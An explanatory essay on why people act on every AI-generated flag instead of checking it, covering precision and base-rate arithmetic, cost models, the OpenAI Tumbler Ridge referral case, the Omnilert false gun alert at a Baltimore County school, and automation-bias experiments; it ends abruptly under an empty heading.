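# Why acting on every AI-flagged issue can look more responsible than checking them

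## Flags, false alarms and the cost of checking

Automated systems scan network logs for break-ins, hospital records for early signs of infection, bank transfers for money laundering and chatbot conversations for threats of violence. When something meets a system's criteria, the system raises a flag, which is a warning or a recommendation to act. The flag usually goes to a person, such as a nurse, judge, bank compliance officer or school principal, who has to decide how to respond.

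Someone who receives a flag from an AI system can act at once, check first, or dismiss it. Checking means gathering evidence on whether the flag is true, or whether the proposed action is safe, before acting. Dismissing a flag is one kind of override, a decision that goes against the system's flag or recommendation. Acting on every flag is appealing because nobody who does it can later be accused of ignoring a warning. Sometimes it is also the best policy. In other cases it is far worse overall than checking but still looks responsible, largely because different people bear the consequences of different mistakes.

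### Why most flags for a rare problem are false

A false alarm is a flag where nothing was wrong. A miss is a real problem that nobody acted on, because the system never flagged it or because someone dismissed the flag. A system's precision is the share of its flags that are true. People easily confuse precision with accuracy in the everyday sense, but a detector can classify 99.9% of cases correctly and still have a precision of 2%.

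Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for software that looks for computer break-ins. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) give the numbers. A site produces 1,000,000 log records a day, suffers one or two intrusions, each touching about ten records, and has one security officer to handle the alarms.

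At the higher figure of two intrusions, 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion and the other 999,980 are harmless. As an illustration, a detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 1,000 would raise 20 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision would be just under 2%, so the officer would find nothing wrong in about 98 of every 100 alarms.

The general formula uses three rates: the base rate b (the share of cases the system examines that have the problem), the detection rate d (the share of real problems it flags) and the false alarm rate f (the share of harmless cases it flags).

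precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, harmless cases outnumber real ones by so much that even a small f produces far more false alarms than true flags. Raising d cannot help much, and in the example d is already perfect. Cutting f to one in 100,000 would leave about ten false alarms a day against 20 true flags and raise precision to two-thirds. Axelsson therefore concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The base-rate fallacy in his title is the failure to consider how rare the problem is. In a passage reproduced in the UBC slides, he says the result surprises him too.

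Flags with low precision are still useful. In the example, a flagged record is roughly a thousand times more likely to belong to an intrusion than a record picked at random. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, people who forget the base rate end up acting on every signal, at great cost, while people who ignore the signals make the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies that fall between the two.

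### What acting and checking cost

How far to go in either direction depends on a handful of quantities. Let p be precision, A the cost of acting on a flag, L the harm of a miss, c the cost of a check, and m the chance that a check wrongly clears a true flag. Assume that checks clear every false alarm and that action on a true flag prevents the harm completely. The average cost per flag is then:

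- A for acting on everything
- c + p(1 − m)A + pmL for checking everything
- pL for dismissing everything

The middle expression has three parts. The check costs c every time. With probability p(1 − m), the flag is true and the check confirms it, which adds the cost of acting. With probability pm, the flag is true and the check wrongly clears it, which adds the full harm.

The numbers in this example are invented and in arbitrary units. An organisation receives 100 flags with a precision of 0.05, so five are true. Acting on a flag costs 100, missing a true one costs 10,000, and checking one costs 10. A check wrongly clears a true flag 2% of the time. Acting on all the flags costs 10,000. Checking them all costs 2,490, made up of 1,000 for the checks, 490 for acting on the confirmed flags and 1,000 in expected harm from the wrongly cleared ones. Dismissing them all costs 50,000.

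Checking therefore costs about a quarter as much as acting on everything, but it carries one liability that acting on everything avoids. Over 1,000 flags, the organisation should expect to miss one real problem and have a record showing that somebody reviewed the warning and dismissed it.

The employee who handles the flags bears different costs. Suppose they bear only a tenth of A, because most of the cost of acting falls on whoever gets searched, treated, detained or delayed. They bear all of c, because checking takes up their own working day, and they face blame worth 20,000 for each true flag they wrongly dismiss. Acting on all 100 flags then costs the employee 1,000. Checking costs them 3,049, made up of 1,000 for the checks, 49 for their share of the actions that follow and 2,000 in expected blame. Checking is the cheapest policy for everyone taken together, but it costs the employee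 who makes the choice about three times as much as acting on every flag.

| Case (100 flags, precision 0.05) | Act on all | Check all | Dismiss all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's costs, A = 100 | 10,000 | 2,490 | 50,000 |
| The employee's own costs | 1,000 | 3,049 | 100,000 |
| Everyone's costs, A = 20 | 2,000 | 2,098 | 50,000 |

In this example, blame keeps the employee from dismissing the flags, and any amount above 200 per miss is enough to do so. The employee acts on every flag instead of checking because needless action costs the person who orders it so little. An employee who faced the same blame but also carried the whole of A would pay 10,000 for acting and 3,490 for checking, and so would check. For that employee, blame would have to exceed about 85,000, more than eight times the real harm, before acting on everything became cheaper.

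The kind of blame also matters. Under outcome accountability, others judge a person by how things turned out, and under process accountability, by how the person reached the decision. An employer who held strictly to process would not punish someone for a flag they had properly checked and cleared in good faith. Without that blame, the employee in the example loses 1,049 by checking and 1,000 by acting. The gap nearly closes, but acting is still slightly better for the employee, so the employer would also have to give them time for checks or make them bear more of the harm of needless action. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formally models a similar gap as an extra personal loss for errors made against a recommendation.

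The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which acting on a flag costs 20 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same. Acting on all the flags then costs 2,000, and checking them costs 2,098, so acting on everything is right for everyone, whatever the motives of the person who does it. With these numbers, checking becomes the better choice once A, the cost of acting, rises above about 21. Many real responses, such as repeating a blood test or asking a customer to confirm a payment, may well cost that little relative to the harm they guard against.

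*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) makes a similar comparison in medicine. It derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The numbers above give the same kind of thresholds for precision. With A at 100, dismissing is best below about 0.1%, acting is best above about 30%, and checking is best in between. With A at 20, the upper threshold drops to about 4.6%, so a precision of 5% is just high enough to favor acting without checking.

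The assumptions are open to some doubt, especially the unstated one that checking causes no significant delay. If more than about 15% of the harm from confirmed flags occurred during the wait for a check, acting at once would cost less, even with A at 100. So the case for checking is much weaker for a possible gunman in a corridor than for a suspicious invoice. The assumption that checks clear every false alarm matters less. If one false alarm in five were wrongly confirmed and led to needless action, checking would cost 4,390, still less than half the cost of acting on everything.

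The simple model has another weakness, and correcting it favours more checking. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* argues that the standard thresholds recommend too little testing because they assume a test gives a yes-or-no answer with fixed error rates. Many tests give a graded result, and the best place to draw the line depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The fixed m above has the same defect. Someone who knows that a miss costs 10,000 can insist on strong evidence before clearing a flag, and accept that a few more false alarms will get through.

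### Which mistakes leave a trace

The arithmetic gives equal weight to equal amounts of harm from a miss and from needless action, but people in public life rarely do, partly because the harm from a miss is much easier to find afterwards.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had flagged the killer's account and banned it in June 2025. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning. In this report's terms, OpenAI checked the flag and cleared it for the purpose of police referral, although it did ban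 the account.

All of this was public within two weeks of the shooting. By 26 February, OpenAI had said that it had since changed its rules and that the new ones would have sent the case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, it promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and further work on how it assesses imminent and credible risk. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW, 2026). In September the province sued in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, The Canadian Press, 2026). Nobody can be sure that a call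 would have stopped the attack, but the accusation is easy to make and follow because there is a date, an account and a decision to point to.

The harm from mistaken referrals is much harder to measure. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company first investigates serious cases in more depth, then notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk. Even so, outsiders cannot work out what share of the referrals were correct or how the mistaken ones affected the people reported.

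One referral did become public. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, those 54 days belong under A. We know about them only because the arrest made the news.

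Needless action is hard to trace, partly because the harm tends to be spread over many people in small amounts, such as a lost afternoon, a frozen payment or an unpleasant visit. They may never learn that an automated flag led to it. A needless action also usually ends the same way as a successful one, with no disaster. If police visit someone after a flag and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. Whoever ordered the visit can count it as a success either way.

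Hindsight distorts the view of dismissed flags in the opposite direction. In the worked example, 95 out of 100 flags are false, and dismissing any of them would have been correct, but no inquiry ever examines those dismissals. After a disaster, investigators pick out the one flag that was true and read it without the 95 false ones that looked much like it at the time.

This difference in visibility has exceptions. Needless action is very visible when it is dramatic and affects one identifiable person in front of witnesses. But in routine work, someone who expects to answer for their mistakes has good reason to worry more about the flag they dismissed than about the 95 people they troubled needlessly.

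### Three explanations for acting on everything

A person may act on every flag because of that worry, because they believe the flags too readily, or because doing so is the best available policy. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case.

Researchers on automation have studied over-trust more than any other explanation. They call it automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or the absence of one, without weighing other available evidence. It leads people to act on wrong cues (errors of commission) and to fail to act when the system gives no cue (errors of omission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found both kinds of error where decision aids are imperfect. The base-rate fallacy can easily lead to over-trust, because a person who hears that a detector is 99.9% accurate may take each of its flags as nearly certain.

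*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reserves the term "automation bias" for cases where contrary evidence was within the person's reach, so following a wrong flag does not always qualify. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows the bias if other instruments contradict it, but not if the pilot had no other information. The paper also excludes operators whose workload left no reasonable chance to look. It separates a weak form of the bias, where people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, where people see it and follow the machine anyway, like the pathologists in one experiment who gave up their own correct estimates for wrong ones from an AI.

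People can act on flags to protect themselves without having any false belief about the machine. A decision is defensive when someone makes it to avoid blame, although another option would serve the people affected better. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent admitted to at least one, and the average was 2.5. Managers may well under-report such decisions, even anonymously. Defensive decisions were more common in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. Artinger and colleagues also distinguish defensiveness from caution, since a fund manager who buys an overpriced asset because everyone else is buying it takes a risk to protect themselves. The same motive could thus lead people to dismiss flags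 in a workplace that punishes needless action more harshly than misses.

The remaining explanation is that acting on everything really is the best policy, as in the row of the table where A is 20. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational where it reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify at all or within a reasonable time. Relying on an imperfect aid can also be sensible. In the experiment reported in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid were 88.67% accurate overall, compared with 83.68% for people without one.

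To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can start by asking the people who handle the flags what share they think are true, and comparing the answer with the real precision. If they over-trust the flags, their estimate should be too high, and they should check more once they learn the right figure. People who are protecting themselves may know the precision and still act on every flag. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that fits this second pattern. Many did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable for predicting behaviour, yet preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. A survey of attitudes can't show how these people would rule in a given case, but it does show that people can rely on a tool without trusting it much.

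A more direct test varies how much blame people face while keeping the flags the same. If people act on fewer flags when their decisions are anonymous, or when the law protects those who checked carefully, self-protection was at least part of the reason. If people simply trust the AI too much, changing the blame should have no effect, or should have one only because people who expect to answer for a decision look harder at the evidence. To detect that second possibility, experimenters need to record what people looked at as well as what they decided.

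Judging whether the policy is sound requires adding up the harm and expense to everyone, including the people subjected to needless actions. An organisation that acts on every flag for good reasons should be able to say roughly what share of its flags are correct and how much harm and expense a false alarm causes, and it should adjust the policy when either figure changes. An organisation that has never measured them could have the right policy only by luck.

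Researchers in medicine have tried to separate motives by fitting rival models to doctors' choices. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, examined whether doctors follow a threshold, and whether expected utility, regret or a mixture of intuition and deliberation best explains their decisions. Regret makes motives harder to separate, because a doctor may overtreat from fear of their own remorse even when they expect no lawsuit or angry supervisor. A promise of anonymity would not remove that fear.

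The explanations also overlap, because over-trust and self-protection concern a person's motives while soundness is a property of the policy. A credulous employee and a frightened one both do the right thing when A is 20 and the wrong thing when A is 100. To correct the mistake at 100, the credulous employee needs to know the precision, while the frightened one needs blame to be allocated differently. OpenAI's wider referral rules after Tumbler Ridge are just as ambiguous. A company might adopt them because it was worried about the next lawsuit, or because it had honestly concluded that it had been underestimating L. The number of referrals doesn't show which reason applies. Figures on how many referrals proved true, and on what happened to the people in the others, would at least show whether the wider rules do more good than harm.

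## A school gun alert that was cancelled and still brought armed police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. An AI system connected to the school's cameras had mistaken something in his hand for a gun. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school district's safety staff had checked the images, seen no gun and cancelled the alert, but eleven minutes later the school's principal reported it to a police officer, and the armed response went ahead.

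The system, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring. The monitoring service costs the district $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student.

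### From 7:04 to 7:23

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), published eight days after the incident, gives a timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 pm. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police department reviewed and cancelled it.

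At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

By then Allen had finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket. He told Griffin (2025), in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, that several officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag. Three teammates were with him, and body-camera footage shows officers approaching the group with guns drawn before handcuffing them, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026).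 Allen said he wondered whether the officers were going to kill him.

### Who could act without knowing the alert was off

Omnilert's reviewers saw the image first and could either drop the alert or forward it to the school district. A company spokesman told Griffin that the object closely resembled a gun, so the reviewers verified the image and forwarded it within seconds. Forwarding was the easy choice because the worst mistake a reviewer can make is to drop an alert about a real gun. Forwarding a picture of a bag of crisps only passes the decision to someone who knows the school, which is reasonable as long as the next check works.

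The district's Department of School Safety reviewed the alert next. According to the district, only this office can validate or cancel an alert. If it validates one, it notifies the police, and if it cancels one, nobody takes further action. Its staff had the most to lose from missing a real gun, because the decision on record would have been theirs. They still cancelled the alert, with a police representative taking part. So the case doesn't support the idea that people who could be blamed for missing a gun will always escalate.

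The principal had no formal part in the decision. The district sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators "for awareness purposes", but a principal who receives an alert can still phone a police officer. She did not know that the safety office had cancelled this one. If she waited and the gun was real, students might die, and people would ask why she had not acted on a picture of it. She may also have doubted that anyone at the central office was checking alerts at seven in the evening.

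The timing weakens the case for her call, though. If the safety office had validated the alert, it would have notified the police at about 7:06. By 7:17, another report could speed up the police response only if nobody in the office had looked at the alert, and contacting the office was the way to find out. The principal told investigators that she tried to contact safety staff. The Baltimore Banner's November 2025 report on the investigation does not make clear whether she tried before or after she alerted the resource officer.

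The resource officer then had a principal's report of a possible gun and little reason to suspect that it was out of date. The officers the precinct sent had even less information. They were looking for a person with a weapon, and hesitating in front of an armed person could get them killed. The police department said they had responded appropriately and proportionally to the information they were given. That is probably fair to the officers in the cars, but it leaves out what the department as a whole already knew. According to the Banner, ten of the fifteen people who received the Kenwood notification worked for the police.

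There was also time to catch the mistake, because six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. A dispatcher could have checked the alert's status while the officers were on the road, without delaying them, and called them back.

### How the cancellation got lost

Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also told it had been cancelled. If so, both messages went to the same people, but fewer of them took in the cancellation.

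Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, looked into why. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily miss the cancellation notice. The principal said she saw it only after speaking to police personnel, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

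Meanwhile, the alert had spread beyond the original fifteen recipients to the precinct and the officers it sent, but without the cancellation. In a later lawsuit, the students allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the alert. A screenshot would make the problem worse because it would not change when the alert was updated.

The number of recipients matters because a single person who misses the cancellation can set off a police response. Suppose the district cancels 2,000 alerts, each sent to 15 people, and recipients overlook the cancellation and call the police for one in every 10,000 alerts they receive. The expected number of needless calls is 2,000 × 15 ÷ 10,000, or three. With three recipients per alert, it would be 0.6. The rate is invented, and a principal is surely more likely to call than someone at police headquarters, but the risk grows with the number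 of recipients.

Charles County, another Maryland district that installed Omnilert in 2023, sends its alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting who sees the alerts can prevent miscommunication. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger. With a short list of recipients, a real alert could go unread if the few people on it were busy or asleep. Baltimore County could keep its long list as a safeguard but require everyone on it to confirm an alert's status with the safety office before calling the police.

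It is hard to establish whether the district had such a rule in October 2025. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported, based on the spokesperson's account, that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Six days later, the district was describing notices to principals as purely for awareness and promising to make sure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols". Since the people running the district described a principal's role in both ways within a week, it would be unfair to expect the principal to have been certain of it on the night.

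### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's November 2025 report criticised the procedures around the software. According to Matthews's summary, weak procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were active threats. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not confirm this because it produced no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

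The investigators recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month. The change of format may well do more good than the training, because a principal who had forgotten the training would still understand an alert that opened with a large "cancelled" across the image.

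The report also addressed complaints that the software singles out students of colour. The investigators found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. That doesn't establish the absence of bias, because a detector that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if it handles contrast between an object and a hand differently on darker skin. Testing for this would mean comparing error rates across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, remained unconvinced, and also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities had Allen and his teammates been white.

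The investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. They did not accept that the software had simply mistaken a crisp packet for a gun. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way he held it. Its spokesman said the image still looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it was not one. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so the public can't judge what it looks like.

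### Whether the system "worked as intended"

In the first days, spokespeople for Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended. In November 2026, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that what happened to them should not have happened, but it kept to much of this defence. It stressed that safety staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome".

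The defence holds for the software and the first two rounds of review. The inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, show how much the design depends on those rounds. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a police response. Axelsson found the same effect of rarity in intrusion detection. A district that expects to cancel more than 99 of every 100 alerts needs each cancellation to prevent a police response, but in this case armed police came after the alert was cancelled.

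The students' lawyers describe the same finding as a false-positive rate above 99%, which overstates the evidence. Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Stoddard's claim that Charles County has had no false positives goes too far in the other direction. He appears to count toy guns as correct detections, since he also described contacting parents about students whom the system had flagged with toy weapons. Anyone comparing districts would first have to define a correct detection.

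*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) reports that the Kenwood alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If that is right, the number could have misled anyone who read it. Fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed the police, so unless scores that high are very unusual, the chance that such an alert is a real emergency cannot be close to 90%. The score may reflect only how closely a shape matches the guns in the software's training images.

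### The case for moving fast

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its system allegedly missed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. In May 2026 a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the student alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. The student also accuses Omnilert of failing to explain how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the software. No court has ruled on these claims.

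Escalating every alert would not have helped at Antioch if, as the suit alleges, the system failed to detect the gun. But the shooting does show how much harm a missed gun can do, and when the harm is that large, even a careful check can be worse than no check. Suppose the model from the first section assigns a loss of 100 to a needless police response, 10 to a check and 1,000,000 to a missed gun. If reviewers wrongly clear 2% of real guns, sending the police without checking has the lower expected loss once precision exceeds about 0.45%. Baltimore County's "fewer than 1%" could be above or below that threshold. If reviewers wrongly clear only one real gun in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 8%, and checking is clearly better at Baltimore County's precision.

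So the argument depends on how often trained reviewers look at a real gun and clear it. The inspector general's figures do not settle this, because they count the alerts that needed the police and not the guns that reviewers failed to recognise. The figure of 1,000,000 may also be too high, because many guns in schools never lead to a shooting and the police cannot prevent every shooting that does begin. The figure of 100 may be too low, because each visit by armed officers carries some risk of them shooting a child. The Banner reports that Baltimore County staff were sent thousands of alerts. If the police responded to every alert, even 2,000 over two years would bring armed officers to a school nearly three times a day.

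The other argument for acting at once is that checking takes time. At Kenwood the review took about two minutes and the police took about six to arrive, so checking first would have lengthened the response to a real gun from roughly six minutes to eight, a long delay in a shooting. Police could avoid the delay by setting off while the safety office reviews the images, but only if a cancellation reliably reaches the officers before they get out of their cars.

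The case for the system would be much stronger with evidence that it had caught real guns. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said the district and police had shared examples in which Omnilert captured information that "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the public statement containing his remark gives no dates, places or descriptions of weapons. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025) describes another false alarm at a school in the same district in November 2025.

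### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other current and former students filed suit in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County against Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They accuse school officials of deploying the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

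In Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, the students allege that at least six police cruisers came, officers ordered all four of them to their knees, and an officer explained only after the search, "it's the Omnilert". They also say the principal never acknowledged the cancellation. Their claims include negligence and violations of the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. None of this has been tested in court. The district has declined to discuss pending litigation.

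The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything similar until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers make more detailed proposals in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, and officers would be told when a call had started with an AI alert. Neither measure would slow the response to a real gun. Dispatchers would also verify an alert's status before sending anyone, which would take some time unless the status was already on their screens.

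Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, sees the case as a test for the whole industry. A win for the students would give companies like Omnilert a financial reason to avoid needless police responses, while the Nashville suit gives them one to avoid missing guns. The students could sue because they knew exactly what had happened to them and why, which people affected by false alarms often don't know.

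### What can be said about motive

The record shows a failure of communication and authority. The principal did not know that the alert had been cancelled, and she acted on a matter that was someone else's to decide. She may also have been protecting herself, since nobody could have blamed her for ignoring a gun once she had reported it, but that is an inference. A principal who thought only of her students' safety and believed the alert was still active might have done the same.

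It is no easier to establish that she trusted the machine too much. She watched the video and enlarged the image, so she did more than accept the software's alert, and Omnilert's trained reviewers had also judged that the scene showed a gun. The lawsuit may produce better evidence. Self-protection would be a much more plausible explanation if messages showed that she doubted the image, or if phone records indicated that she had read the cancellation before she contacted the resource officer. Records of unanswered calls to the safety office before 7:17 would make it less plausible.

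## Experiments and surveys on people who must answer for their decisions

The Kenwood principal's motives are hard to reconstruct. In a laboratory, researchers can control how often a machine is wrong, what they tell people about it, and whether those people must justify what they did.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which compared performance on the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

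Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce an event six times, and six other times it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

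Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it 65% of the time. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong recommendations, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aid improved accuracy overall. Out of every 100 events, the group that used it got about 11 more right where the aid was right and about six more wrong where it was silent or wrong. Most of those extra errors were avoidable, because the correct information was on the same screen.

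Over-trust seems the obvious explanation, but the students did not think especially highly of the aid. They guessed on average that 82% of its recommendations had been right, when the true figure was 94%. By the test suggested earlier, they trusted it too little. They followed most of the wrong recommendations anyway, perhaps because they had stopped looking at the gauges. Beliefs did matter within the group, since students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer themselves. (Skitka's commentary reads this result the other way round, apparently by treating a high estimate of the aid's failures as a high estimate of its reliability.)

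The students who followed the most wrong recommendations also tended to agree that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the tasks, with a correlation of 0.66. They may have meant only that the aid did the monitoring, rather than that it protected them from blame. They had little to fear, since they took part for course credit and would not be disciplined for mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports four explanations from Skitka, none of which is fear of blame: people take mental shortcuts, slack off when they share a task, feel less responsible for shared work, and obey authority, which a computer can seem to have.

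A second experiment in the NASA report tested remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no detectable effect, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each one or adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Students who also learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong recommendations, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These results suggest that organisations may gain little from responding to a mishandled flag with a firmer instruction to check.

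Professional pilots did no better in a related trial that Aviation Today describes. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough and that leaving the engine running would have been safer. Shutting it down might still look prudent, because an engine fire is worse than the loss of an engine.

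### When accountability reduced errors

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same three researchers asked whether people would check more if they had to answer for their performance. Participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Errors of omission and commission both fell, according to the literature review in Wilkins's *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019). Jovchevski and colleagues add that the 2000 study found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following their wrong recommendations.

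It matters that both kinds of error fell, because accountability can either make people better at telling real problems from false alarms or only change which mistake they prefer to make. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, use signal detection theory to separate the two effects. Their example is analysts who must judge whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Guilty and innocent countries can produce similar evidence, so every analyst will make some errors. Equally skilled analysts can still differ in how much evidence they require before judging a country guilty, and one who dreads missing a weapons program will accept many false alarms to avoid it.

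Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer scores the evidence for each of 1,000 flags, of which 50 are true, and acts on those that score above a threshold. The scores for true and false flags form two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. If the threshold is halfway between the centres, the reviewer will wrongly clear about 8 true flags and act needlessly on about 151 false ones. If fear of a miss leads the reviewer to lower the threshold by one standard deviation, they will wrongly clear only about 1 true flag but act needlessly on 475 false ones, without having become any better at reading evidence. They take about 48 extra needless actions for each miss they avoid, which is justified if a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless action, but not if it does only 20 times as much.

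Skitka's accountable participants missed fewer events and also followed fewer wrong recommendations, probably because they were looking at the instruments more. If they had only become more afraid of missing something, they would probably have pressed more buttons, missing fewer events but following at least as many wrong recommendations.

Other results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed the difference. In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check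 the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. The experimenters' instructions may also have added little because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. If so, the results with students are weaker evidence about nurses or compliance officers than they seem.

Evidence was still sparse two decades after the first experiments. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, the 2000 experiment and Shah and Bliss's, apparently overlooking the one with pilots. In Wilkins's own experiment, half of the 40 participants expected to be interviewed after playing a computer game, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

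### Who is asking, and about what

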